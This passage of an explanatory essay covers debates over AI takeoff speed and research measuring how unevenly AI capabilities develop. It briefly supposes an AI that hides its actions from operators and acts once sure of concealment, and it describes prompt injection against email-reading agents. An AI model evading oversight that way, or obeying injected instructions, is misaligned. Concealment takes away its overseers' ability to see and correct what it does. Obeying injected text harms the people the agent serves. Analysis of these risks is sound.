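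In Drexler's scenario, partly capable AI comes first almost by definition, and no single system may ever need to be broadly superhuman. The services could together surpass humans in every domain while each was superhuman only in its own field. This is an extreme case of the earlier problem of what counts as one system. Drexler thought general agents were possible, but expected that many powerful services would already exist when they were built, and that some of these could help with safety.

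Customers may still prefer general agents. Coordinating fifty services takes work, and a company that wants a product designed, tested and sold might pay for one system that handles everything. Knowledge from one field can also help in another, which gives a system trained on many fields an advantage over specialists. Both points weaken the prediction that abilities will stay in separate systems, but they matter less to the prediction that weaker systems will come first, because someone could still sell specialised services before a good general agent existed.

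Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took a position that leaves more room for general systems. In an interview published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he contrasted the "brain in a box" and "smooth expansion" scenarios described earlier. In a smooth expansion, single systems also gradually become more general, so the scenario could include both Drexler's services and general-purpose models.

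Garfinkel, too, expected the first system that can do everything to already be far better than people at most tasks. The systems just before it would therefore also be remarkable. A system that beat experts in nineteen of twenty domains would be very valuable, unless the twentieth was needed for nearly all the others. With that exception, this supports Christiano's claim about the value of slightly worse versions.

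Garfinkel thought a smooth expansion could make AI safer because people would have some warning of what was coming. They could also notice failures in weaker systems and fix them before stronger ones had the same faults, and researchers could use AI tools to work on safety. He tentatively put the probability of a very large jump below 10 percent.

The value of these benefits depends on whether weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones. Yudkowsky imagines a system that partly understands its situation and avoids some of the actions its operators would dislike. The operators take this as good news and carry on. A reader of Christiano's essay had a different worry, that in a slow takeoff a safe AI might have to compete with several dangerous ones already in use, whereas in a fast takeoff the first safe AI would face only human opponents. Christiano agreed that neither case is strictly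 easier.

A smooth expansion could still be short. A later model published by Open Philanthropy gives a median of three years between AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them.

### Precursors that exist and do not matter

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through "Takeoff speeds" passage by passage, and then debated it with Christiano. Yudkowsky accepted that one can usually find a weaker version of a technology by looking hard enough, but argued that it may come only shortly before the full version or have almost no practical effect. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile of uranium and graphite was almost able to do so.

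Yudkowsky argued that similar technology need not have similar impact. An AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 percent of the final system's ability, let alone 95 percent of its effect on the world. He asked where to find the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin, had nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also cited AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, which added only a little to existing AI methods yet broke the trend in Go.

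Christiano argued that AlphaGo improved quickly because Go had received little investment. Individual programmers had written much of the earlier software, so easy gains were still available when DeepMind, a large laboratory, took up the problem. Even this jump equaled only a few years of earlier progress. He expected powerful AI to emerge from an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research, where no newcomer could find such easy gains. He guessed that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research.

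This answer depends on investment rising early enough. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day changed their minds. In that case, weaker systems would have existed without speeding up the research. His argument therefore rests partly on a prediction that laboratories will use AI once it is useful.

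Yudkowsky's strongest example of a small difference with large consequences comes from nuclear physics. If each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average, the reaction dies out, but if each causes 1.001, it grows. After 10,000 rounds, an initial million fissions would become about 45 in the first case and about 22 billion in the second. Self-improving AI could behave similarly, so that a system just short of sustaining its own improvement would have little effect, while a slightly better one would transform the world.

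But unlike a reactor with no other source of energy, research already advances without AI. Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when it contributes about as fast as they do, and sees no reason why this should first happen with an AI that doubles its ability every ten seconds. Years before a system could improve explosively in a day, an earlier one would have been able to do so in a month, and that earlier system would have taken off first.

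Even so, Christiano described fast progress, with doubling times shrinking from 12 months to 6 and then 3. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into 24 months. Physical limits would prevent that, but the early doublings show how little time there might be. With the four-year deployment lag used earlier, systems from the start of this acceleration would not have spread widely by its end, so the weaker AI in wide use would have to date from before it.

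Thresholds can also lie in the world around the AI. A system that can hide 95 percent of its actions from its operators has a reason to do nothing suspicious, while one certain of hiding all of them might act at once, so a gradual gain in ability can change behaviour abruptly. Regulation can have a similar effect on useful products. Yudkowsky thought people could already design a vaccine in a day, so designing it in an hour would make little difference when approval takes years. His example of a weaker product was a true self-driving car, built with the same technology as the AI that ends the world, which regulators would have approved a few years later.

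Christiano doubted that bureaucracy would block nearly everything. He listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines as areas where AI could raise output. Some governments might forbid the necessary building, but he thought it improbable that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that every developed country rejects open borders, despite the economic gains he expected from them, so governments can all make the same mistake. Better knowledge of neural networks would not settle this disagreement about regulation.

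Christiano and Yudkowsky also struggled to find a near-term prediction they disagreed on. OpenAI had just shown Codex, a model that writes code, and Christiano thought it was still close to useless. He expected coding assistants to improve in small steps and to speed up programming considerably before AI became dangerous. His rough guess was that their revenue would climb quickly to some starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by five years of stagnation, or by a huge leap within two years and adoption by programmers everywhere.

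Christiano complained that someone who allows for both gradual and dramatic progress should not claim credit when events look dramatic. He also thought that if an AI able to end the world could appear suddenly, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear suddenly too. Yudkowsky could explain their absence by regulation, or by saying that only the final system crosses the threshold. A decade of gradual commercial progress is therefore consistent with his view but does little to confirm it.

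Christiano asked Yudkowsky about a world ten years later in which AI was "a pretty big deal" but still lacked the core of general intelligence. Yudkowsky said this would surprise him only mildly. He imagined self-driving cars, a much better Codex, and a hundred-billion-dollar AI companion industry. His view therefore allowed for widespread, partly capable AI. But he denied that such systems must be close in power to the one that matters most, or must double the economy before it arrives.

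### Why world output may be the wrong measure

World output is an appealing measure because it covers everything people pay for, but it can hide enormous changes. A reader of Christiano's essay imagined AI making half of the economy's goods extremely cheap to produce and leaving the rest almost unchanged. If people keep buying the two halves in fixed proportions, making the first half ten times cheaper lets the economy produce about 1.8 times as much. Making it 10,000 times cheaper still only about doubles the original output. In that case, measured output is a poor guide to how advanced the AI is.

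New technologies can even reduce growth at first. In the discussion of Kokotajlo (2020), *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Matthew Barnett pointed to economic research on technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer. Firms had to restructure at considerable cost before the gains arrived. With a long delay like this, AI would fail Christiano's test even if it was already in wide use.

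*A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that steady growth in AI's own output can also fail the test. AI starts as a tiny part of the economy, so even very rapid growth hardly affects the total until AI output is comparable to human output. The table assumes that world output is the sum of AI output and a constant human output.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output as a share of human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the previous four years | Takeoff by Christiano's test |
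|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 200% | 185% | slow |
| 3 times | 100% | 98% | on the boundary |
| 5 times | 33% | 33% | fast |
| 10 times | 12.5% | 12.5% | fast |

AI grows at a constant rate in every row, yet the last two rows count as fast takeoffs. In the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a reply evidently by Christiano also puts the boundary between slow and fast takeoffs at roughly threefold growth a year. He added that AI and people make each other more productive, so AI raises output well before it can replace people, which makes a takeoff slower by this measure. Another participant thought this effect was small enough to ignore.

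In this reply, Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from the 30 percent he gave when he wrote his essay to 40 or 50 percent. Nearly all of that probability was now on outcomes close to the boundary with slow takeoff. He still gave less than 10 percent to the much more abrupt scenarios, and that figure had continued to fall. His higher number is compatible with Garfinkel's low odds of a very large jump because the two estimates are for different events.

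Kokotajlo makes a more fundamental objection. He thinks the most important moment is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that this could easily come before growth accelerates. Raising world output requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, and AI has to be cheaper than workers to replace large numbers of them. A very capable system that costs a million dollars a day could be far too expensive for most jobs but still worth the money to a political faction trying to take power.

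He draws a comparison with European colonialism. Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years, and by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. On this reading, the decisive events came well before economic statistics showed anything unusual.

A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* compressed the same history to a modern timescale. American output would double in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then again in seven, with events becoming plainly extraordinary during the second doubling. The commenter would not have been surprised by this and wondered whether any real disagreement remained. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was also unconvinced by the historical precedent. He expected companies to develop AI products much faster than earlier products,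 fast enough to speed up economic growth in the months or years before a substantially better system existed.

Most of these scenarios weaken the link between AI and economic growth without reversing the order of arrival. In one, AI persuasion tools damage public debate so badly that governments can no longer deal with the risks. Partly capable AI would then have spread widely and done harm without visibly raising growth. Kokotajlo also describes a cold war in which the major powers keep most of their best AI research off the market. The weaker systems would then exist, perhaps for years, but few people outside the governments and laboratories that owned them would have used them.

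## 2023 to 2026: how uneven capability came to be measured

The debates of 2008 to 2021 depended on how far apart in time AI would surpass people in different domains, but the participants had no good measurements of how uneven AI was. The best-known evidence was a 1988 observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec. As Morris and colleagues recount in their 2026 paper on jaggedness, he found that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation, while low-level perception took a great deal. People tend to expect the reverse, because they see and walk without effort but struggle with algebra. This mismatch is now called Moravec's paradox.

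GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could handle complex language tasks after a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, where computers had been ahead of people for decades. AI was still uneven, but its weaknesses had changed with the technology, so Moravec's paradox is a poor guide to which abilities machines will acquire last.

### The consultants and the jagged frontier

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to do realistic consulting work under one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4 (then the most capable model available), or GPT-4 with videos and documents on how to write good prompts.

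About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market, in 18 tasks that ranged from brainstorming to writing a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could produce useful answers to these tasks from simple prompts, so the tasks lay inside the frontier. The other half advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without much human guidance.

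| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI were also about 25 percent faster. On the brand case they were right 19 percentage points less often, averaged over the two AI groups. The prompting advice seems to have lowered accuracy further, although the difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant. Graders who did not know the correct answer found AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong, so a manager reading them would have had little chance of spotting the wrong ones.

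The weaker consultants gained most on the shoe tasks. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), an article from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, where several of the researchers work, reports that consultants who scored in the bottom half on a preliminary test improved by 31 percent and those in the top half by 11 percent. The measured gain also depended on who graded the work and what they judged. Overall quality rose by 30 to 34 percent, but when design students with footwear experience judged only the creativity of the shoe ideas, the improvement was 12 to 14 percent.

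The experiment shows that two tasks can look similar to an experienced professional and still lie on opposite sides of the frontier. It can't show how common tasks outside the frontier are, because the researchers included only one and designed it to be there. It also measured people using AI, while a capability profile compares AI with people. The 19-point loss came partly from GPT-4's mistakes and partly from consultants who trusted them, so better training or more suspicion among the consultants might have reduced it without any change in the model.

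The working paper appeared in September 2023, and the journal *Organization Science* published the article in March 2026, nearly three years after the release of the version of GPT-4 that the consultants had used. Its numbers are therefore weak evidence of where the frontier lies today.

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, popularised a related term, "jagged intelligence", which describes the AI itself. In a post quoted by the Indian Express, he wrote that some things work extremely well while "some things fail catastrophically (again by human standards)", and that it isn't always obvious which is which. He contrasted this with humans, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. This suggests that AI's abilities don't improve together, a claim that benchmark data can test.

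### Putting a number on jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, published their jaggedness index in January 2026. For each task *i*, they take the system's score *x*, subtract the human mean *μ* and divide by the standard deviation of human scores *σ*:

*zᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *μᵢ*) ÷ *σᵢ*

The result is the number of human standard deviations by which the system is above or below the average of the reference group. Anything above 3 then counts as 3, and anything below −3 as −3, so that one extreme result can't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of these clipped values over all *N* tasks:

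*J* = √[ Σ(*zᵢ* − *z̄*)² ÷ *N* ]

Here *z̄* is their mean. *J* is 0 for a perfectly smooth profile and can't exceed 3.

The worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is an American school mathematics competition with 15 problems, and ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 13.2 on AIME, against a human mean of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5. That puts it (13.2 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human mean. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41 percent, against a human mean of 64.2 and a standard deviation of 22.8, which gives −1.02.

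| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Mean | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two values. Gemini 3 Pro scores better overall and is less jagged, because it improved much more at its weaker task. Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method and leave real estimates to later research. A different pair of tests could easily have shown the newer model to be more jagged.

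Some of the smoothing in the example was almost inevitable. A perfect score on AIME is only 2.50 human standard deviations above the mean, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room to improve in mathematics and a lot of room in visual reasoning. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 is 1.57 standard deviations above the mean, so a system that got everything right on both tests would still have an index of 0.47. That unevenness would come from the difficulty of the tests and the spread of human scores, not from any weakness in the system.

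The two tests also compare the models with different groups of people. AIME entrants are students who have already done well in an earlier competition, whereas the baseline for the visual puzzles comes from ordinary adults. If ordinary adults took AIME, most would presumably score close to zero, and both models would reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. The index would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model would still look smoother, but both would look much more jagged than before. A profile that mixes reference groups therefore can't show how much of the unevenness comes from the AI and how much from the choice of groups.

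Clipping hides unevenness at the top of the scale. If a system is 4 human standard deviations ahead in one domain and 40 ahead in another, both values count as 3, so its index is zero. The same happens to any system that is above the limit in every domain, so a falling index may only mean that more results have reached the limit. Morris and colleagues call the ceiling somewhat arbitrary and mention a measure based on medians as an alternative.

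Clipping matters little for the order of arrival, because the last crossing date is the same whether AI is 4 or 40 standard deviations ahead in a domain it has already passed. A more serious limitation is that the index doesn't show whether a system is ahead of people or behind them. A system with values of 3 and 1 has the same index as one with values of 1 and −1, although only the second still trails people at anything. The lowest value in the profile is more informative. On the two tests in the example, Gemini 3 Pro's lowest value was already positive.

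### A score out of a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its domains from psychology. For over a century, psychologists have given people batteries of mental tests and worked out which scores tend to rise and fall together. The leading summary of that work, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, groups human abilities into broad categories. The paper leaves out physical skills and scores an AI on ten of these categories, each worth up to 10 points. A total of 100 means that the AI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

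| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's lowest score was a zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one has recently learned. GPT-4 had also scored zero two years before. People use this ability to recall the name of someone they met yesterday or follow a formatting rule that colleagues agreed on earlier in the week. Developers partly compensate by putting long documents and records of earlier work into the model's prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one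 is expensive and fails when a job requires days or weeks of accumulated context.

Unlike the jaggedness index, the score gives no credit for exceeding the human standard. A model that knows far more facts than any person can earn at most 10 points for knowledge. This makes the score useful for studying the order of arrival, because any domain below 10 is one where AI has yet to reach the standard. But a well-educated adult is a lower standard than an expert in each domain, so even a system with 100 points might not be broadly superhuman. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that some strategically important kinds of AI, including one that could carry out all of AI research without people, could arrive before or after AGI.

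The standard deviation of the ten domain scores rose from 2.7 for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5, so by this rough measure AI became slightly more uneven as its total score doubled. The later of the two Gemini models was less uneven than the earlier one, though the results aren't strictly comparable, because a point here is not a human standard deviation. GPT-5 got full marks in two domains but still scored zero in another, a gap that could easily have gone unnoticed with only two tests.

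Adding up the domain scores can hide a serious gap, as the creators of the overall score point out. An AI could score 90 with no long-term memory storage, and the total would not show that it had a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes the same objection to equal weights and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that the overall score is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain offsets weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the domain scores together, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero because each has a zero in at least one domain.

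The choice greatly affects forecasts. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the total grew by about a point a month. A straight line through the two totals reaches 100 in early 2029, but a straight line through the two results for memory storage stays at zero. Neither is a good forecast, since two models are too few for a trend and someone could solve the memory problem suddenly. But only the second line concerns the last crossing date, which could remain unknown even if the total rose steadily to 90.

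The scores also involve judgement, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed test. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but two careful graders can reach different totals. In August 2026 the project's page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, which newer models had overtaken by then, so the zero for memory storage applies to the AI of 2025.

### Capabilities behind the test scores

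A benchmark score can be hard to interpret even within one domain. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, a technical report mostly from researchers at Cambridge, illustrates this with a high jumper. An athlete's 85 percent success rate is of little use unless one also knows how high the bars were, but if one knows that the athlete can jump two metres, one can predict how they will do at any height.

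To find the equivalent for AI, the researchers had two language models rate from 0 to 5 how much each of about 19,500 test questions demanded of various mental capabilities. Difficult questions often demand many capabilities at once, so the researchers merged the capabilities they couldn't tell apart, leaving eight. They then gave the questions to six AI systems and used a statistical model to estimate, from the right and wrong answers, how much of each capability a question could demand before a system began to fail.

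These estimates are far more uneven than the raw scores. On average, the six systems correctly answered 65 percent of the questions that required social cognition and 46 percent of those that required object permanence. Their estimated capabilities were 4.1 and 0.3 respectively, on a scale where each step multiplies the difficulty by about 2.7. The gap is so large partly because, in the model, success depends mostly on the weakest relevant capability. The researchers chose that rule because it worked well on simulated systems whose true capabilities they knew, and they leave open whether it holds for real tasks.

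The profiles show where AI struggles with the demands of a test, which is somewhat different from jaggedness relative to humans. An estimate of 4.1 for one capability and 0.3 for another doesn't mean that AI is further ahead of people in the first. The researchers wrote the levels with a rough idea of how many adults would manage each, but they haven't yet tested people on the questions, and they don't assume that level 4 is equally hard for every capability.

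The best of the six systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from the rest mainly in capabilities where AI was weak. It reached 4.25 for planning, while the next best system reached 2.37. The systems differed much less in knowledge and language. Instrumental reasoning and object permanence were still among Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakest capabilities. Six systems, several of them small, cheap versions of larger models, are limited evidence of a trend, but the results do suggest that one weak capability can improve quickly while others remain weak.

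The report also includes a survey of 410 employees, who divided points among the capabilities their work requires. Planning was among the most important in nearly every activity, from checking and decision-making to customer service, so AI's weakness in planning affects many kinds of jobs. How much it matters depends on whether other strengths can make up for it. Suppose a task needs two capabilities equally and an AI has 16 units of one and 1 unit of the other. If strengths fully compensate for weaknesses, its suitability is the ordinary average, 8.5. If the weaker capability sets the limit, its suitability is 1. The report uses the geometric mean, which gives 4, as a reasonable compromise. The weaker capability comes closer to setting the limit when AI replaces a worker than when it helps one, because a human colleague can supply whatever the AI lacks.

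### One index for general capability

Other researchers have summarised AI's performance in a single number and found that this works surprisingly well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 41 benchmarks. No single benchmark can compare early models with the latest ones, because early models fail nearly all of a hard benchmark and the latest models get nearly everything right on an easy one.

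The index solves this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Psychologists use the same seemingly circular method to compare students who sat different exams. If models A and B are run on an easy benchmark, and models B and C on a hard one, B's results on both make it possible to compare A with C.

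For each benchmark, an S-shaped curve links the index to the expected score. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the answers right. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. A model at 126 should score about 20 percent and one at 162 about 90 percent. These are roughly the values that Epoch AI gives for GPT-4 in March 2023 and for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model in June 2026. The points themselves are as arbitrary as degrees of temperature, so a rise from 126 to 162 doesn't mean that AI became 29 percent more capable. (Which companies have led the index, and for how long, comes up later.)

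A single number can summarise 41 benchmarks only if they rank models in a broadly similar order, which they do. For 17 benchmarks with enough shared results, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes general capability as the dominant dimension in the data. It jokingly calls the largest remaining dimension "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

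Researchers disagree about how many dimensions AI capability has. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that Epoch found two, another study found one, and another found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). It attributes the differences mainly to the studies' choice of models and to sets of benchmarks that cover too little of what minds can do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that correlations will be higher when benchmarks cover many years, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. The general factor then partly reflects bigger models and better training, which raise most scores together over time.

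This makes Karpathy's contrast with the human brain look too strong. People's scores on different mental tests are also positively correlated, and one common factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation. AI abilities rise together to a considerable extent, as human ones do. AI differs in how its level in each domain compares with ours.

### How abilities can rise together and still cross years apart

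A strong general factor might seem to imply that AI will pass people in every domain at about the same time. It doesn't, because a correlation measures whether two scores move together and ignores how far each is from the human level. Imagine that the general index rises by exactly 10 points a year, and that performance in three domains depends on nothing else. The index values at which AI reaches the human level are invented:

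| Domain | Index at which AI reaches the human level | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | start |
| B | 150 | 2 years later |
| C | 190 | 6 years later |

Every new model is better than the last in all three domains, so the rank correlation between any two of them is a perfect 1. AI nevertheless spends six years ahead of people in A and behind them in C. In general, when one factor drives everything,

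gap between first and last crossing = difference between the highest and lowest human thresholds ÷ yearly rise in the index

With the four-year deployment lag used earlier, partly capable AI comes into wide use first in this example. If the index rose by 20 points a year instead, the gap would shrink to three years, which is too short for the AI that crossed first to spread. The profile would still be just as jagged at every value of the index. How long an uneven profile lasts therefore depends on both its shape and the speed of general progress, and faster progress makes a jump look more likely.

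From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the real index rose by about 11 points a year. Putting the human thresholds on the same scale is much harder, because the index ranks models against one another and includes no people. Some tests are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. A person's results might correspond to an index score of 110 on one benchmark and 170 on another, and averaging the two would hide the unevenness the comparison was meant to measure.

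Benchmark correlations also miss a domain in which every model fails, because if all the models score zero, their scores don't vary and can't correlate with anything. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so adding that domain to a comparison of the two would not have changed the strength of the general factor.

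## Why AI capability is uneven, and whether it will stay so

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 far above GPT-4 at mathematics but no higher at storing long-term memories. How long such a gap lasts depends on its cause. Developers may close a gap quickly if they haven't worked on it yet, but one that comes from the way models learn could last until someone invents a different way for them to learn.

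Helen Toner's October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, described several causes of AI's uneven capabilities and argued that AI may well stay uneven. Toner works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. In one of her examples, the previous year's leading models answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions correctly but struggled to say whether lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

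### Tasks that a computer can mark

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the choices behind its successful attempts more likely. This requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. For a programming problem, a computer can check an attempt in seconds by running the software's tests. The test result is a verifiable reward, a training signal that can be checked automatically. For business strategy, one of Toner's examples, results may take years to appear, and even then it may be unclear whether the strategy or the economy was responsible.

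In a November 2025 post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, Karpathy describes this as a question of how far an AI can practise. The AI has to be able to start again after a failure, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one. Mathematics and much of programming meet these conditions. Toner gives planning children's summer camps as an example of a task that doesn't. It involves weighing dates, reviews and where the children's friends are going, which doesn't take great intellect, but it is hard to write a program that scores the result.

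People can do the marking instead. AI companies employ thousands of workers to pick the best of several answers, then train their models further on the choices. But people mark slowly, and they favor answers that look good to them, which can include wrong ones, as the consulting experiment showed. Training on human preferences could therefore make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

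### What developers choose to train on

Even among tasks that a computer can check, developers train models on some far more than others. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, argues that they build practice environments for skills that earn money, above all programming, and probably leave many other checkable tasks out of training. He uses chess to show how much data matters. OpenAI's models played it much better after GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5, possibly because the company had added a lot of chess to the training data. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes his advice to users about reinforcement learning (RL): "If you're in the circuits that were part of the RL, you fly." Karpathy expects users to struggle with tasks outside that training.

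A small experiment shows how strongly the choice of data can shape a model's abilities. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 random boards it had never seen. But when it was given a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, and it gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 percent.

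Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million of them will probably include none. Every solution in the training data passed through a board one move from the end, but almost always after many other moves. The model had apparently learned to finish long solutions without learning to recognise a nearly finished board.

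A six-year-old could solve Bhatia's easiest board without practising on easy boards, so missing data can't be the whole explanation. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that language models generalise poorly, meaning they often fail to apply what they have learned to problems that differ from their training data. She describes a study by Apple researchers who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The small kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. All the models in the study did substantially worse when the problems included such details.

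Mitchell traces the problem to how language models learn. They learn to predict text, whereas a child explores the world, cares about what happens and has a body that can get hurt. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The evidence for poor generalisation is much stronger than the evidence that a body or personal desires would solve it, since nobody has trained otherwise similar models with and without them. Whatever the cause, if models generalise poorly, developers can use new data to fix each weakness they know about, but the models may still fail on the next unfamiliar variation.

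### Work that depends on memory, people and places

An AI also needs to know the circumstances of a job. A code base provides this information in an ideal form, because it is already text that someone can paste into the model's prompt. Toner contrasts it with the work of a colleague who manages their centre's finances. She uses several awkward university websites, some of the official guidance is out of date, and she has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to phone or email them. Little of this is written down in one place, and a system built to handle it at Georgetown would probably have to be rebuilt for another university.

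Such knowledge is harder to acquire without lasting memory, a cause Toner leaves out. Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents were not yet like employees, partly because "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." He expected it to take about a decade to fix this and their other deficiencies. By February 2026, according to another post on Willison's blog, he thought coding agents had gone from basically not working to basically working during December 2025. Coding agents could perhaps improve this quickly without lasting memory because a code base records much of what they need to know.

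Some settings also contain people who want the AI to fail. A scientist who uses AI to analyse data has colleagues who all want a correct answer, but an agent that reads a bank's incoming email may receive messages designed to deceive it. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page, hoping the agent will follow them. Toner considers this a particular obstacle in military work, where a capable adversary has a strong incentive to look for weaknesses.

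Physical work is another source of unevenness, even in jobs that people think of as purely mental. Some materials research suits existing robots, which can mix powders and liquids and measure the result. But Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts in a machine shop, finds out why they don't quite work and builds others. An experienced colleague could advise him over a video call, so the advice is cognitive work by the usual definition. But the colleague learned what to say from decades of handling equipment, and Toner doubts that an AI without such experience could do as well. She makes a similar point about relationships. AI can already build rapport with one person by text, but that is very different from managing a video call with many people who have conflicting aims.

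Poor generalisation and missing data delay the point at which AI passes people in a domain. Adversaries and unwritten context can also delay adoption after that point, because a firm may have to secure the system and write down its own working practices before it can use the AI's abilities. Software development is unusually free of all these obstacles because it is valuable, it already exists as text, computers can check much of it, and it needs no physical labour. AI should therefore pass people early in software and spread quickly there, while the domains with the most obstacles come last. That favours the claim that partly capable AI will be in wide use before AI surpasses people in every domain.

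### Gans's bridge

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, offers a mathematical account in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. He places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the correct answer at certain points on the line and estimates the answers in between. The correct answer wanders up and down at random from one task to the next, so the estimate becomes less reliable further from a known point:

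expected squared error = distance to the known point on the left × distance to the known point on the right ÷ length of the gap

The expected squared error is 0.5 in the middle of a 2-unit gap and 2 in the middle of an 8-unit gap.

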